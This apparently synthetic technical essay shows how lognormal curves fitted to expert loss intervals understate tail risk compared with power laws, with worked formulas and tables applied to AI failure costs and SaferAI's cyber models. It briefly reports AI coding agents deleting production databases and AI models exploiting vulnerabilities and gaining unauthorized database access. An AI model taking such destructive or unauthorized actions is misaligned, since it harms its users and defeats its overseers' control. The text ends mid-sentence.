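# How elicited loss intervals understate tail risk from advanced AI failures

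## Loss intervals, lognormal curves and power laws

A loss interval is a range for the cost of some event, together with the probability that the true cost will fall inside it. Risk analysts ask experts for such ranges when they have few records of past losses. They then fit a probability curve, often a lognormal, to the range and use it to estimate how large a very rare loss would be. The method is common in cybersecurity, and some people who estimate the cost of failures in advanced AI systems now use it too. If the largest AI losses follow a power law instead, a lognormal can greatly underestimate the rarest ones.

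Suppose an expert says, with 90 percent confidence, that a serious failure of an AI system would cost between $1 million and $100 million. By convention, the remaining 10 percent is split evenly, leaving a 5 percent chance of a loss below $1 million and a 5 percent chance of one above $100 million.

This interval describes severity, the size of one loss once a failure has happened. Estimating a year's total also requires frequency, the number of such losses in a year. A quantile is the value that a loss stays below with a given probability, so the expert's $1 million is the 5 percent quantile of severity and the $100 million is the 95 percent quantile. The median is the 50 percent quantile. The mean is the average over a large number of losses, and a few enormous ones can raise it well above the median. The tail is the part of the curve that covers rare, very large losses, here roughly those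 above $100 million.

### Fitting the lognormal

A quantity has a lognormal distribution if its logarithm follows the ordinary bell curve. Two numbers fix the curve: the median m, and the spread σ (sigma), which is the standard deviation on the log scale. The chance that a loss exceeds some amount x is

P(loss > x) = 1 − Φ( ln(x / m) / σ )

where Φ(z) is the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, comes out below z.

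The expert's two figures are enough to find m and σ. On the log scale $1 million is 13.82 and $100 million is 18.42. A bell curve is symmetric, so its centre must lie halfway between those points, at 16.12, which is $10 million in ordinary money. The square root of low times high gives the same answer directly:

m = √(low × high) = √(1 million × 100 million) = 10 million

For the spread, 90 percent of a bell curve lies within 1.645 standard deviations of its centre. The distance from one end of the interval to the other is therefore 3.29 standard deviations, and

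σ = ln(high / low) / 3.29 = 4.605 / 3.29 = 1.40

Any quantile is then m × e^(zσ), where z, the matching point on the standard bell curve, is 2.326 for the 99 percent quantile and 3.090 for the 99.9 percent quantile. One serious failure in a hundred would cost more than about $260 million, and one in a thousand more than about $756 million. The mean loss is m × e^(σ²/2), or about $27 million, and fewer than one loss in four exceeds it.

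In a lognormal fit, the ratio between the two ends of the interval determines how far the tail extends beyond the top. If the top is 100 times the bottom, the 99.9 percent quantile is about 7.6 times the top, whether the losses are in thousands or billions. The expert's only statement about losses above $100 million is that they have a 5 percent chance. How that 5 percent is divided between losses of $150 million and losses of $50 billion depends entirely on the analyst's choice of curve.

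### The power law

A power law, or Pareto distribution, has a simpler formula:

P(loss > x) = (θ / x)^α, for x at or above θ

Here θ (theta) is the smallest loss the curve covers, and α (alpha) is the tail index. A smaller α means a heavier tail. When α is 1, a loss ten times larger is always ten times rarer. The table compares such a curve with the lognormal from the expert's interval, where the two agree at $100 million.

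| Loss larger than | Lognormal | Power law with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |
| $1 billion | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 200 |
| $10 billion | 1 in 2.5 million | 1 in 2,000 |

Under the lognormal, the chance of exceeding a given loss falls by a factor of 100 between $100 million and $1 billion, and by a factor of about 1,250 between $1 billion and $10 billion. The logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve, so each tenfold increase moves the same distance further from the centre, and the curve drops faster further out. Under the power law, the chance falls by the same factor, 10^α, with every tenfold increase. A loss that has passed $1 billion is therefore as likely to pass $10 billion as a loss that has passed $100 million is to pass $1 billion, and the same holds at every larger size.

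The mean of a power law is αθ / (α − 1) when α is above 1. When α is 1 or below, the mean is infinite. The average loss then keeps growing as losses accumulate, because occasionally one exceeds all the earlier ones combined.

### Where the recipe comes from

Hubbard and Seiersen's *How to Measure Anything in Cybersecurity Risk* (2016) proposes replacing the risk matrix, the grid on which an organisation scores each threat from 1 to 5 for likelihood and again for impact. Instead, an expert estimates the chance that an event happens within a set period, such as a year, and gives a 90 percent interval for the loss if it does. A spreadsheet then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which generates a large number of random trial years. In each trial year, random numbers determine whether each event happens and, if so, how much it costs, using a lognormal distribution fitted to the expert's interval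 with the 3.29 rule above. The yearly totals form a loss exceedance curve, which shows the chance that losses will exceed any given amount.

The reasons given for using the lognormal are practical. It cannot produce a negative loss, whereas a normal curve wide enough to include a few extreme events also gives some probability to a negative number of stolen records. The lognormal is also skewed to the right, with many modest losses and a few very large ones.

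A second source is FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk), a method that splits a risk into parts which people can estimate one at a time. The FAIR Institute, which promotes it, defines risk as the probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss. The Open Group's *Standard for Risk Analysis (O-RA)* formally describes the method. Analysts estimate a minimum, a maximum and a most likely value, so that the outcome has a 5 percent chance of falling below the minimum and a 5 percent chance of exceeding the maximum. To check their confidence, they play a game that the standard credits to Hubbard, choosing between winning $1,000 if the true value lies inside their range and winning $1,000 on a wheel that pays out 90 percent of the time. Anyone who prefers the wheel should widen the range. Analysts estimate frequencies in the same way. In the FAIR Institute's *Calibrated Estimation for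 FAIR™ Cyber Risk Quantitative Analysis*, an analyst works towards a 90 percent range of 0.5 to 6 attempts a year to compromise a database.

For a loss that may have a "fat tail", the Open Group suggests the lognormal. It otherwise takes no position on which curve is right and does not require software makers to offer any particular one, so a tool can conform to the standard without offering a power law. In an appendix of selected distributions in their book, Hubbard and Seiersen describe the power law as suited to extreme, catastrophic possibilities, "even more than lognormal", and advise it where rare catastrophes must keep nontrivial probabilities. They mention earthquakes, power outages, epidemics and other cascading failures. They also give the example of forest fires, most of which stay within an acre, though occasionally one covers hundreds.

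The main text, by contrast, uses the lognormal in its ready-made spreadsheet and warns that the curve may produce unrealistically large extreme losses when the interval is wide. For an interval from $1,000 to $10 million, the fitted curve gives a 1 percent chance of a loss above $67 million. An analyst who finds that too high can reconsider the range or cap the simulated loss at a maximum. Hubbard and Seiersen rightly note that experts often mistake the upper bound for the worst case. But capping losses at the upper bound builds that mistake into the model and removes the tail.

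The recipe appeals largely because the expert supplies only two figures and a spreadsheet calculates the rest. Austin (2016), in *Cipher Book Review, Issue E134*, welcomed it as an alternative to the arcane practice of multiplying a "medium" by a "low", and liked that readers could follow the spreadsheet's calculations and defend the results. In *Practical Cyber Threat Cost Analysis*, a post for the security company Varonis, Buckbee writes that curve-fitting software often cannot tell lognormal data from power-law data, so the choice "often just depends on what's more convenient", and the lognormal is easier. Buckbee uses the lognormal for the middle of the loss curve, where the two can look almost identical, and had relied on power laws in earlier posts about the tail. Banks faced the same choice of curve for their operational losses, which come from failed processes, people and systems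 or from outside events.

Advocates of these methods usually look for error in the expert rather than in the curve. In *Reducing cybersecurity risk* (2016), an article about the book, Samuelson holds that organisations almost always understate risk for three reasons: their experts are overconfident, nobody updates their models, and nobody scores their forecasts. A perfectly calibrated expert would avoid all three problems but could still understate the tail by using the wrong curve.

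This recipe is still in use. Lefler, in *Bayesian Cybersecurity Loss Forecasting*, uses a lognormal for the size of a loss and a Poisson distribution, the standard curve for counts of independent events, for the number of losses in a year. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) proposes a lognormal based on each industry's published median loss and 95 percent quantile. σ is then the log of the ratio of the quantile to the median, divided by 1.645 because the two points span only half the interval. According to diffuser, in the newsletter article *The Moon Exploded*, Tony Martin-Vegue's 2026 handbook asks experts for the median as well as the two ends of the interval, which gives the analyst a way to check the curve. If the expert in the example put the median at $4 million instead of $10 million, no lognormal could pass through all three points, and the analyst would learn that the curve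 did not fit that expert's beliefs.

### Uses for AI losses

It is natural to use the recipe for AI because hardly any loss records exist. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, describe coding agents (AI systems that carry out software tasks on their own) that deleted production databases and wiped home directories in 2025 and 2026. But insurers have no closed claim histories for AI agents, so the paper tests its pricing scheme on simulated customers, recorded agent sessions and general security incidents. The shortage of useful records may last. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for AI insurance, anticipates actuarial tables but notes that they will go out of date quickly while the technology changes this fast.

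The most direct use of the lognormal for AI is in the Delegation Risk Framework's *Damage Distributions*, part of an online guide to the harm that an AI agent might do. It gives a lognormal and a 90 percent interval for each kind of damage. For a data breach, the median is $200,000, σ is 1.2 and the interval is $20,000 to $2 million. The top of that interval is 100 times the bottom, as in the expert's example, so the 3.29 rule would give a σ of 1.40. The difference between the two values of σ looks like casual rounding, but it raises the 99.9 percent quantile from about $8 million to about $15 million.

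A companion page, the Delegation Risk Framework's *Risk Calculator*, simulates 10,000 scenarios and suggests starting values for each type of component. For AI agents it suggests a median damage of $2,000 and a σ of 1.1, the widest spread it suggests. One failure in a thousand would then cost more than about $60,000, which is less than a third of the guide's own median for a data breach. An analyst who kept these defaults would treat the sort of incident that Xu and colleagues worry about as nearly impossible. The guide lists extreme events as the hardest to estimate, and the Delegation Risk Framework's *Estimates Registry* presents the numbers as hypotheses to test and invites proposals for better families of curves.

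Other AI risk models use curves with even thinner tails. *An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach* (2025) follows FAIR and enters a minimum, a most likely and a maximum loss for an AI failure, for instance $1,000, $4,000 and $8,000 in lost productivity. The results of 1,000 simulated years are unstable at both extremes, so the paper drops everything outside the 10th and 90th percentiles. It then reports a worst annual loss of $81,589 at the 95 percent level of the remaining years, which is roughly the 86th percentile of all the simulated years. This trimming discards the top of the distribution, which the instability suggested needed more attention.

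*Dark Speculation* (2025) separates the number of catastrophic AI events from the loss in each. In its simplest case, the loss from an event follows an exponential distribution, in which every additional dollar reduces the chance of a larger loss by the same proportion. An exponential curve with the example's mean of $27 million would have a 99.9 percent quantile of about $184 million, a quarter of the lognormal's. The paper uses the exponential case as an illustration and stresses that an analyst must first be able to specify how large the loss would be if an event occurred. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), from SaferAI, fits bounded curves to expert estimates and recommends separate models for tail risk.

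Even where data exist on a narrow type of AI-related loss, the spread is wide. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) estimates that each copyright violation by an AI model might cost between about $300 and $3 million, a 10,000-fold range for a harm that is not catastrophic. It compares this estimate, on a log scale, with 202 court awards of statutory damages from 2011 to 2020.

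## How far off the lognormal is if losses follow a power law

Some people who use the lognormal know that its tail may be too thin. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard*, which proposes a lognormal for the cost of a security incident, notes that this choice "understates the extreme tail" but gives no figure. With the same expert and the same interval, the estimate for the worst failure in a thousand can be 10 percent off, which is good enough for almost any purpose, or sixty times too low, which is no use to anybody buying insurance or setting aside reserves.

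The understatement factor is the true quantile divided by the quantile from the fitted lognormal, so a factor of 10 means that the lognormal's quantile is ten times too low, and a factor below 1 means that it is too high. The far quantiles matter most in practice. Hull notes in *The power law* that risk managers often want confidence levels of 99, 99.9 or even 99.97 percent and can seldom collect enough data to estimate them directly. Anyone can reproduce the lognormal half of the comparison with the online estimation tool Guesstimate, which, according to its *input types* page, reads the two ends of a lognormal range as the 5th and 95th percentiles, as the 3.29 rule does.

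A power law may describe all losses, with a curve that passes through both ends of the expert's interval, or only losses above $100 million, with the lognormal correct up to that point. The calculations below cover both cases and assume the interval is correct, so exactly 5 percent of serious failures cost more than $100 million.

### A power law through both ends of the interval

The spreadsheet formula for the power law in the handbook by Hubbard and Seiersen needs two inputs, α and θ. The two ends of an interval are enough to find them. The curve must give a 95 percent chance of exceeding the low end and a 5 percent chance of exceeding the high end:

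(θ / low)^α = 0.95

(θ / high)^α = 0.05

Dividing the upper line by the lower one removes θ:

(high / low)^α = 19

α = ln 19 / ln(high / low) = 2.944 / 4.605 = 0.64

θ is then low × 0.95^(1/α), or about $923,000.

By the formula for α, α is below 1 when the top of the interval is more than 19 times the bottom. An interval from $1 million to $20 million therefore implies an infinite average loss, if the whole curve is a power law. Hubbard and Seiersen's formula for the mean doesn't work when α is below 1, so a spreadsheet that uses it with the example's α of 0.64 returns an average loss of minus $1.6 million.

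To find a quantile beyond the top of the interval, start at $100 million, where the chance of a larger loss is 5 percent. The 99.9 percent quantile is the point where that chance has fallen to 0.1 percent, 50 times lower. On a power law, a 50-fold fall in probability takes a 50^(1/α)-fold rise in the loss. So for any probability p,

power-law quantile = high × (0.05 / (1 − p))^(1/α)

The lognormal quantile, measured from the same point, is

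lognormal quantile = high × e^(σ(z − 1.645))

because the top of the interval lies 1.645 standard deviations above the centre. The spread σ is ln(high / low) / 3.29, and ln(high / low) is ln 19 / α, so σ equals 0.895 / α. Both exponents now contain 1/α, and dividing one quantile by the other gives

understatement factor = e^(c/α), where c = ln(0.05 / (1 − p)) − 0.895 × (z − 1.645)

At the 99.9 percent quantile, ln 50 is 3.912 and 0.895 × 1.445 is 1.294, so c is 2.62. The table uses unrounded values.

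| Quantile | c | Lognormal | Power law, α = 0.64 | Understatement factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 percent | 1.00 | $260 million | $1.24 billion | 4.8 |
| 99.9 percent | 2.62 | $756 million | $45 billion | 60 |
| 99.99 percent | 4.36 | $1.8 billion | $1.7 trillion | 910 |

The lognormal understates the chance of the loss by a factor of e^c. At the 99.9 percent quantile this factor is about 14, so a loss with a 1 in 1,000 chance under the lognormal has a 1 in 73 chance under the power law, and a 1 in 10,000 loss has a 1 in 128 chance. These figures are the same for every interval. The interval's width affects only the size of the error in the loss, because a 14-fold error in the chance becomes a 14^(1/α)-fold error in the loss.

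Since 1/α is ln(high / low) / 2.944, the factor by which the lognormal understates the loss equals high / low raised to a fixed power at each quantile. The power is 0.34 at the 99 percent quantile, 0.89 at 99.9 and 1.48 at 99.99. At the 99.9 percent quantile, the factor is therefore somewhat less than high / low itself.

| Top of interval ÷ bottom | α | Factor at 99 percent | Factor at 99.9 percent | Factor at 99.99 percent |
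|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.28 | 2.2 | 7.7 | 30 |
| 19 | 1.00 | 2.7 | 14 | 78 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 4.8 | 60 | 910 |
| 1,000 | 0.43 | 10 | 470 | 28,000 |

The factors depend only on the ratio of an interval's upper bound to its lower bound. The Delegation Risk Framework's interval for a data breach, $20,000 to $2 million, has the same ratio as the example, so the same factors apply. Its 99.9 percent quantile is about $15 million on the lognormal and about $900 million on the power law. For Hubbard and Seiersen's interval of $1,000 to $10 million, the 99 percent quantile is $67 million on the lognormal and $1.5 billion on the power law.

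There are good reasons to doubt that a power law covers the whole range of losses. In the example it allows no loss below $923,000, so the smallest 5 percent of losses all fall between $923,000 and $1 million. It also puts the median at $2.7 million. An expert who thinks a typical failure costs $10 million would reject the curve, which is one reason to ask for the median. Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2024), in *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models*, note that many losses have a power-like tail without being power-like over their full range. The $1.7 trillion in the table may also be more than the failure could destroy. Albrecher and Beirlant (2025), in *Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry*, warn that a strict Pareto can give probability to unreasonably large or even impossible losses. A ceiling on the loss would bring the far quantiles down. The factor of 60 is therefore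 a severe case of how much the choice of curve can matter when the expert's two figures stay fixed.

### A power-law tail above the top of the interval

A more cautious approach is to keep the lognormal up to $100 million and use a different curve above that, which gives a spliced distribution. Insurers often work this way. Albrecher and Beirlant describe how actuaries model everyday and large claims separately and then have to combine them into one model.

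The quantile formula is the same as before:

quantile = high × (0.05 / (1 − p))^(1/α)

Fitting the lognormal uses both of the expert's figures, so α can no longer come from the interval and the analyst has to get it from another source. The formula is related to the Weissman estimator, a standard tool of extreme value statistics that Albrecher and Beirlant describe. That estimator extrapolates from a high recorded loss and the share of losses above it, using the shape parameter ξ (xi), which is 1/α. Here the expert's $100 million replaces the recorded loss, and the expert's 5 percent replaces the share of losses above it.

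The published estimates of α that Chen and colleagues collect range from about 0.6, for nuclear accidents and cyber losses, to 2, the top of a Swiss regulator's default range for major damage insurance. Data are needed to determine which value suits AI losses. The table shows what each value would imply, with the understatement factor in brackets.

| Curve above $100 million | 99 percent | 99.9 percent | 99.99 percent |
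|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | $260 million | $756 million | $1.8 billion |
| α = 2 | $224 million (0.9) | $707 million (0.9) | $2.2 billion (1.2) |
| α = 1.5 | $292 million (1.1) | $1.4 billion (1.8) | $6.3 billion (3.5) |
| α = 1 | $500 million (1.9) | $5 billion (6.6) | $50 billion (27) |
| α = 0.7 | $997 million (3.8) | $27 billion (35) | $717 billion (390) |

Even with an α of 1, the lognormal underestimates the 99 percent quantile by a factor of less than two, and an analyst who checked it against a hundred losses would probably see nothing wrong. At the 99.9 percent quantile, it is too low by a factor of nearly seven. The error keeps growing further into the tail because the lognormal falls faster than the power law.

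Choosing the wrong curve can understate the tail by as much as setting the expert's upper bound too low by a factor of about 4 to 12. Suppose the analyst keeps the lognormal and the $1 million lower bound and raises only the upper bound. To match the $5 billion loss from a power law with an α of 1, the upper bound would have to rise from $100 million to about $370 million. To match the $27 billion for an α of 0.7, it would have to rise to about $1.2 billion.

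The spliced curve's density (the height of the probability curve) usually jumps at $100 million, where the two pieces join. *Modeling and estimating skewed and heavy-tailed populations via unsupervised mixture models* (2025) gives a smoother version, which it credits to Scollnik. Its density and slope both match at the join, which leaves σ, α and the location of the join free. Placing the join at $100 million, with 5 percent of losses above it and 5 percent below $1 million, determines all three. For 95 percent of losses to fall below the join, α × σ must be 1.74. The low end of the interval then gives a σ of 1.36, so α is 1.28. The 99.9 percent quantile is $2.1 billion, or 2.8 times the original lognormal's.

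The smooth curve gives α without any evidence about the tail, which is a reason to be suspicious of it. It lets the cost of ordinary failures determine how bad the worst ones can be. A wider interval gives a smaller α, and once the top is more than about 360 times the bottom, the mean is infinite. But smoothness is a mathematical convenience, and losses from a large-scale disaster need not lie on the same smooth curve as losses from an AI agent deleting a customer's files. The 2.8 is a reasonable middle figure if the analyst has no other information about the tail, but no evidence supports it.

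### The chance of a loss above $1 billion

A decision-maker may care more about the chance that a loss exceeds some fixed amount than about the size of a one-in-a-thousand loss. For a spliced curve, the chance of a loss above $1 billion is 5 percent × 10^(−α), because $1 billion is ten times the threshold.

| Curve | Chance that a serious failure costs more than $1 billion |
|---|---|
| Lognormal | 1 in 2,000 |
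| Power-law tail, α = 2 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Power-law tail, α = 1.5 | 1 in 630 |
| Power-law tail, α = 1 | 1 in 200 |
| Power-law tail, α = 0.7 | 1 in 100 |
| Power law through both ends, α = 0.64 | 1 in 87 |

With 20 serious failures a year, a billion-dollar loss would occur about once a century under the lognormal and once a decade under a power law with an α of 1.

California uses the $1 billion line in SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models that it enacted in September 2025. The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, an unofficial copy). An analysis of the bill for the California Assembly gives the same threshold.

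The legal threshold and the table match only loosely. The law counts damage to property, including intangible property, whereas an expert's interval might also include lawsuits and lost business. The law also covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. The definition doesn't specify what probability counts as "foreseeable and material", so it is unclear whether a chance of 1 in 2,000 or 1 in 87 would qualify.

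Such incidents have become less hypothetical since SB 53 passed. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) reports that AI models have since found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorized access to external databases. The law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

### When the lognormal does not understate

In the table of quantiles, the lognormal was slightly too high when α was 2. The reason lies in how steeply each curve falls. A power law has the same tail index everywhere. A lognormal has a local tail index, the α of the power law that would fall equally fast at that point, and it changes along the curve:

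local tail index = φ(z) / (σ × (1 − Φ(z)))

where φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z. At the 95 percent quantile, φ(z) is 0.103 and 1 − Φ(z) is 0.05, so the local index is 2.06 / σ. With the example's σ of 1.40, that is 1.47. It rises to 1.90 at the 99 percent quantile, 2.4 at 99.9 and 2.8 at 99.99.

If the true tail has an α below 1.47, it falls more slowly than the lognormal from the top of the interval onwards, so the lognormal understates every quantile beyond $100 million. If α is above 1.47, the true tail falls faster at first, so the lognormal overstates losses. But the lognormal keeps getting steeper, and beyond the point where the two curves cross, it understates them.

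| True α | Crossover loss | Chance of a larger loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1.47 or less | none: the lognormal is too low throughout the tail | |
| 1.5 | $113 million | 1 in 24 |
| 2 | $1.0 billion | 1 in 2,000 |
| 2.5 | $8.2 billion | 1 in 1.2 million |

For an α of 2, the crossover comes at about the 99.95 percent quantile. An analyst who needs the 99.9 percent quantile and has good grounds for an α of 2 or more can therefore use the lognormal fitted to this interval without understating the loss. The lognormal is at most about 17 percent too high for an α of 2, and too high by a factor of at most about 1.6 for an α of 2.5. For an α of 1 or less, the lognormal is too low, and the errors are many times larger.

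This reassurance depends on the interval being wide. Suppose the expert is more confident and gives a range of $3 million to $30 million. The median only drops from $10 million to $9.5 million, but σ halves to 0.70 and the local tail index at the top of the interval doubles to 2.95. Even a fairly mild power law, with an α of 2, now falls more slowly than the lognormal from the top of the interval onward. The table gives the understatement factor at the 99.9 percent quantile for both intervals.

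| True curve | $1 million to $100 million | $3 million to $30 million |
|---|---|---|
| Power-law tail, α = 2 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| Power-law tail, α = 1.5 | 1.8 | 4.9 |
| Power-law tail, α = 1 | 6.6 | 18 |
| Power-law tail, α = 0.7 | 35 | 97 |
| Power law through both ends | 60 | 7.7 |

The last row moves in the opposite direction from the others. If the power law runs through both ends of the interval, narrowing the interval raises α from 0.64 to 1.28, so the tail is thinner and the error smaller. If α is set independently of the interval, a narrower interval thins only the lognormal's tail, and the error grows. The second case is more worrying, because an expert's confidence about ordinary failures may have nothing to do with how rare ones behave. The chance of a loss above $1 billion is about 1 in 70 billion under the lognormal from the narrow interval, and about 1 in 22,000 under a power-law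 tail with an α of 2.

An analyst can also make the opposite mistake and attach a power-law tail to losses that are lognormal. If the tail starts at $100 million with an α of 1.47, the correct steepness at that point, the 99.9 percent quantile comes out 1.9 times too high and the 99.99 percent quantile 3.7 times too high. *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes* (2020) treats this as a general problem. Estimates of the shape parameter tend to reflect the curve at the threshold rather than its limit far out in the tail, which biases extrapolations far beyond the data.

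Data do not always show whether losses follow a lognormal or a power law. Malevergne, Pisarenko and Sornette (2009), in *Gibrat's law for cities*, write the lognormal density as a power law whose exponent rises by ln(λ) / (2σ²) when the loss grows by a factor λ. (This exponent describes the whole density up to a given loss x and rises more slowly than the local index above.) The larger σ is, the more the curve resembles a true power law. With a σ of 3.4, which corresponds to a 90 percent interval whose top is about 70,000 times its bottom, the exponent rises by no more than 0.3 over a thousandfold range. With the example's σ of 1.40, it rises by about 1.2 over a hundredfold range, so a good test with enough large losses could tell the two apart.

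Malevergne and colleagues apply such a test to US city sizes in the 2000 census and find the shape that the spliced curve assumes. A lognormal fits the smaller cities, while a power law with an α of about 1.4 fits the largest thousand or so, which hold more than half the population. Ordinary plots are less useful than a formal test. *Are your data really Pareto distributed?* (2013) shows that when σ is large, two standard plots can rule out a Pareto but cannot distinguish a lognormal from one.

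### The average loss

The tail also affects the average loss, even when α is above 1 and the average is finite. Analysts who never look at the 99.9 percent quantile still need that average for budgets, insurance prices and cost-benefit comparisons.

The lognormal's mean of about $27 million has two parts. Losses up to $100 million contribute $15.9 million and larger ones contribute $10.7 million. Splicing on a power law leaves the first part alone and replaces the second with

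0.05 × high × α / (α − 1)

which is the 5 percent chance of passing the threshold times the average size of the losses that do.

| Curve above $100 million | Contribution of losses above $100 million | Mean loss | Share of the mean from losses above $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | $10.7 million | $27 million | 3 percent |
| α = 2 | $10 million | $26 million | 4 percent |
| α = 1.5 | $15 million | $31 million | 15 percent |
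| α = 1.2 | $30 million | $46 million | 41 percent |
| α = 1.1 | $55 million | $71 million | 62 percent |

For an α of 1.5, the lognormal's mean is only 14 percent too low, which few users would notice among the other uncertainties. The error grows quickly as α approaches 1, where the denominator in the formula for the power law's mean goes to zero. The power law's mean rises by more than half when α falls from 1.2 to 1.1, a difference that would be hard to detect in a small set of losses.

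As α falls, the error becomes large much sooner for an insurer who covers only large losses. Albrecher and Beirlant define the pure premium of such cover as the average amount by which a loss exceeds the retention, the part the customer bears. With a retention of $100 million, the pure premium per failure is $5.7 million on the lognormal, $10 million with an α of 1.5, $25 million with 1.2 and $50 million with 1.1. With an α of 1.1, the lognormal premium is nearly nine times too low, although the overall mean is less than three times too low. With an α of 1, no finite premium would be enough unless the policy had an upper limit. If it covered only the first $900 million above the retention, the pure premium would be $11.5 million, against $5.5 million on the lognormal.

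A simulation can understate the mean loss even when the analyst has chosen the right curve. When α is 1.1, losses above $10 billion make up about half of the mean, but only one failure in 3,200 is that large. A simulation of 1,000 failures has a 73 percent chance of containing no loss that large, and its average will then usually be far below the curve's mean of $71 million. The analyst could run the simulation several times, get similar answers, and wrongly conclude that the estimate had converged.

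## What the interval describes and how often it is right

The calculations so far assumed that the expert's interval, $1 million to $100 million, is a range for the cost of one failure, and that nine in ten failures will cost an amount inside it. Either assumption can be wrong before the analyst chooses a curve. The expert may have had a different quantity in mind, or may have given a range that is too narrow.

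### An average, a single loss or a year's total

An expert asked "How much would a serious failure cost?" could reasonably take the question to mean the next failure, the average over many failures, or the total for a year. The ranges for these quantities differ greatly, even for an expert who knows the loss curve perfectly. Suppose the example's lognormal, with a median of $10 million and a σ of 1.40, is the true loss distribution, and 20 serious failures happen each year.

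| What the range describes | 90 percent range | Top ÷ bottom | 99.9 percent quantile if the analyst reads it as the cost of one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next failure | $1 million to $100 million | 100 | $756 million |
| The average of 100 failures | roughly $18 million to $39 million | 2.2 | $55 million |
| The total for one year | roughly $200 million to $1.1 billion | 5.5 | $2.3 billion |

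An average varies much less than a single loss, because cheap failures offset expensive ones. Although the expert's answer was correct, an analyst who reads the range for the average as a range for single losses gets a 99.9 percent quantile that is 14 times too low. If losses above $100 million follow a power law with an α of 1, it is 90 times too low. Under the fitted curve, a failure has roughly a 1 in 100 million chance of costing more than $100 million, whereas the expert believes that one failure in twenty costs that much.

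Mistaking a year's total for a single loss causes the opposite error. An analyst who then multiplies by 20 failures a year counts the failures twice and gets an estimate about 20 times too high. Somebody will probably notice, because the result is so far above an ordinary year's losses. An estimate that leaves out the tail is harder to catch because it resembles an ordinary year's losses.

Real experts don't know the curve, so their range for the average would be wider than the one in the table. The extra width reflects doubt about the average, which is different from the spread between failures. Risk analysts call doubt about a fixed but unknown number, such as an average, epistemic uncertainty, and more data would reduce it. They call variation from one event to the next aleatory uncertainty, and it remains however much anyone learns. After ten thousand recorded failures, an expert could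 state the average quite precisely, provided the tail is not too heavy, but the next failure could still cost anything from $1 million to $100 million or more.

Experts sometimes misread questions. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot for the AI risk organisation SaferAI in which cybersecurity experts estimated the chance that criminals with an AI model's help could develop and deploy working malware. Seven experts answered every question, and the team dropped the responses of two who had misunderstood what it was asking. A loss has more possible meanings than the chance that one step of an attack succeeds, so questions about losses may be easier to misread.

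### SaferAI's nine cyber models

In a later and larger project, SaferAI deliberately asked about averages. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model calculates the expected annual loss in dollars by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. The team estimated this loss for attackers without AI, for attackers with the best AI of October 2025, and for attackers whose AI could solve every task on two hacking benchmarks.

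The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Because the workload was so heavy, they covered only one of the nine models, ransomware attacks on small companies. Each expert made 50 estimates, one for each of the model's ten factors at each of five levels of AI ability. For each estimate, they gave the lowest and highest plausible values, their best guess, and their confidence, from 50 to 100 percent, that the truth lay between the two extremes. They then discussed their answers in an online workshop and revised them. For the other eight models, the team had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds.

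Next, the team fitted a curve to each expert's answers. For quantities such as damage it used the PERT distribution, which has a minimum a, a most likely value m and a maximum b, with a mean of

(a + 4m + b) / 6

A simulation picks one expert at random, draws one value for each factor from that expert's curves, and multiplies the values. Repeating this many times gives a spread of expected annual losses.

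All the randomness in the simulation comes from the experts' uncertainty about the factors. Each trial applies one damage figure to every successful attack, so no trial contains a year in which one attack costs a thousand times more than the others. SaferAI designed it this way. In its instructions for the language model, reproduced in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, SaferAI asks for a 90 percent interval on the estimate itself, "not reflecting variance within a population". The same paper describes a two-level simulation, in which an outer loop draws the unknown factors and an inner loop draws individual outcomes, but SaferAI left it out to keep the first version simple.

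*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* gives two examples of claims that risk models could support. One is a probability that annual cyber damage exceeds some amount, and the other is 90 percent confidence that expected annual damage exceeds $1 billion. A simulation of averages supports only the claim about expected damage. An expected loss of $100 million a year could mean $100 million every year or $10 billion once a century. For phishing, which causes thousands of similar small losses, the two claims may nearly coincide. They differ greatly for sabotage of a large power or water facility, which might succeed once in decades.

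SaferAI's *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* acknowledges that its three-point estimates capture only uncertainty about the mean, that this probably understates the total risk when losses have a fat tail, and that analysts should model tail risks separately. Murray and colleagues name damage per attack as a factor that is especially likely to have such a tail. The mean should in principle include rare catastrophes, but they doubt that experts can weigh such events intuitively when estimating it, so the estimated mean may also be too low. They also advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

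The models are more reliable for comparisons, such as how much AI raises the risk of ransomware. If AI doesn't change the shape of the damage curve, the missing tail lowers the estimates with and without AI by the same proportion, leaving their ratio unchanged. If AI makes extreme attacks disproportionately likely, the models understate the increase too. Murray and colleagues report that tail risk grows with AI ability, by which they mean that their curves flatten as the experts become less sure of the average loss. Those curves don't describe the tail of the losses themselves.

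### A curve that stops

The PERT would cut off the tail even if the experts had described single losses. It ends at its maximum, b. In SaferAI's procedure, b need not equal the expert's highest plausible value, because the software adjusts a and b until the curve matches the stated range as closely as possible. But b cannot be far above that range. The PERT with the longest tail has its minimum and its most likely value both close to zero, and then

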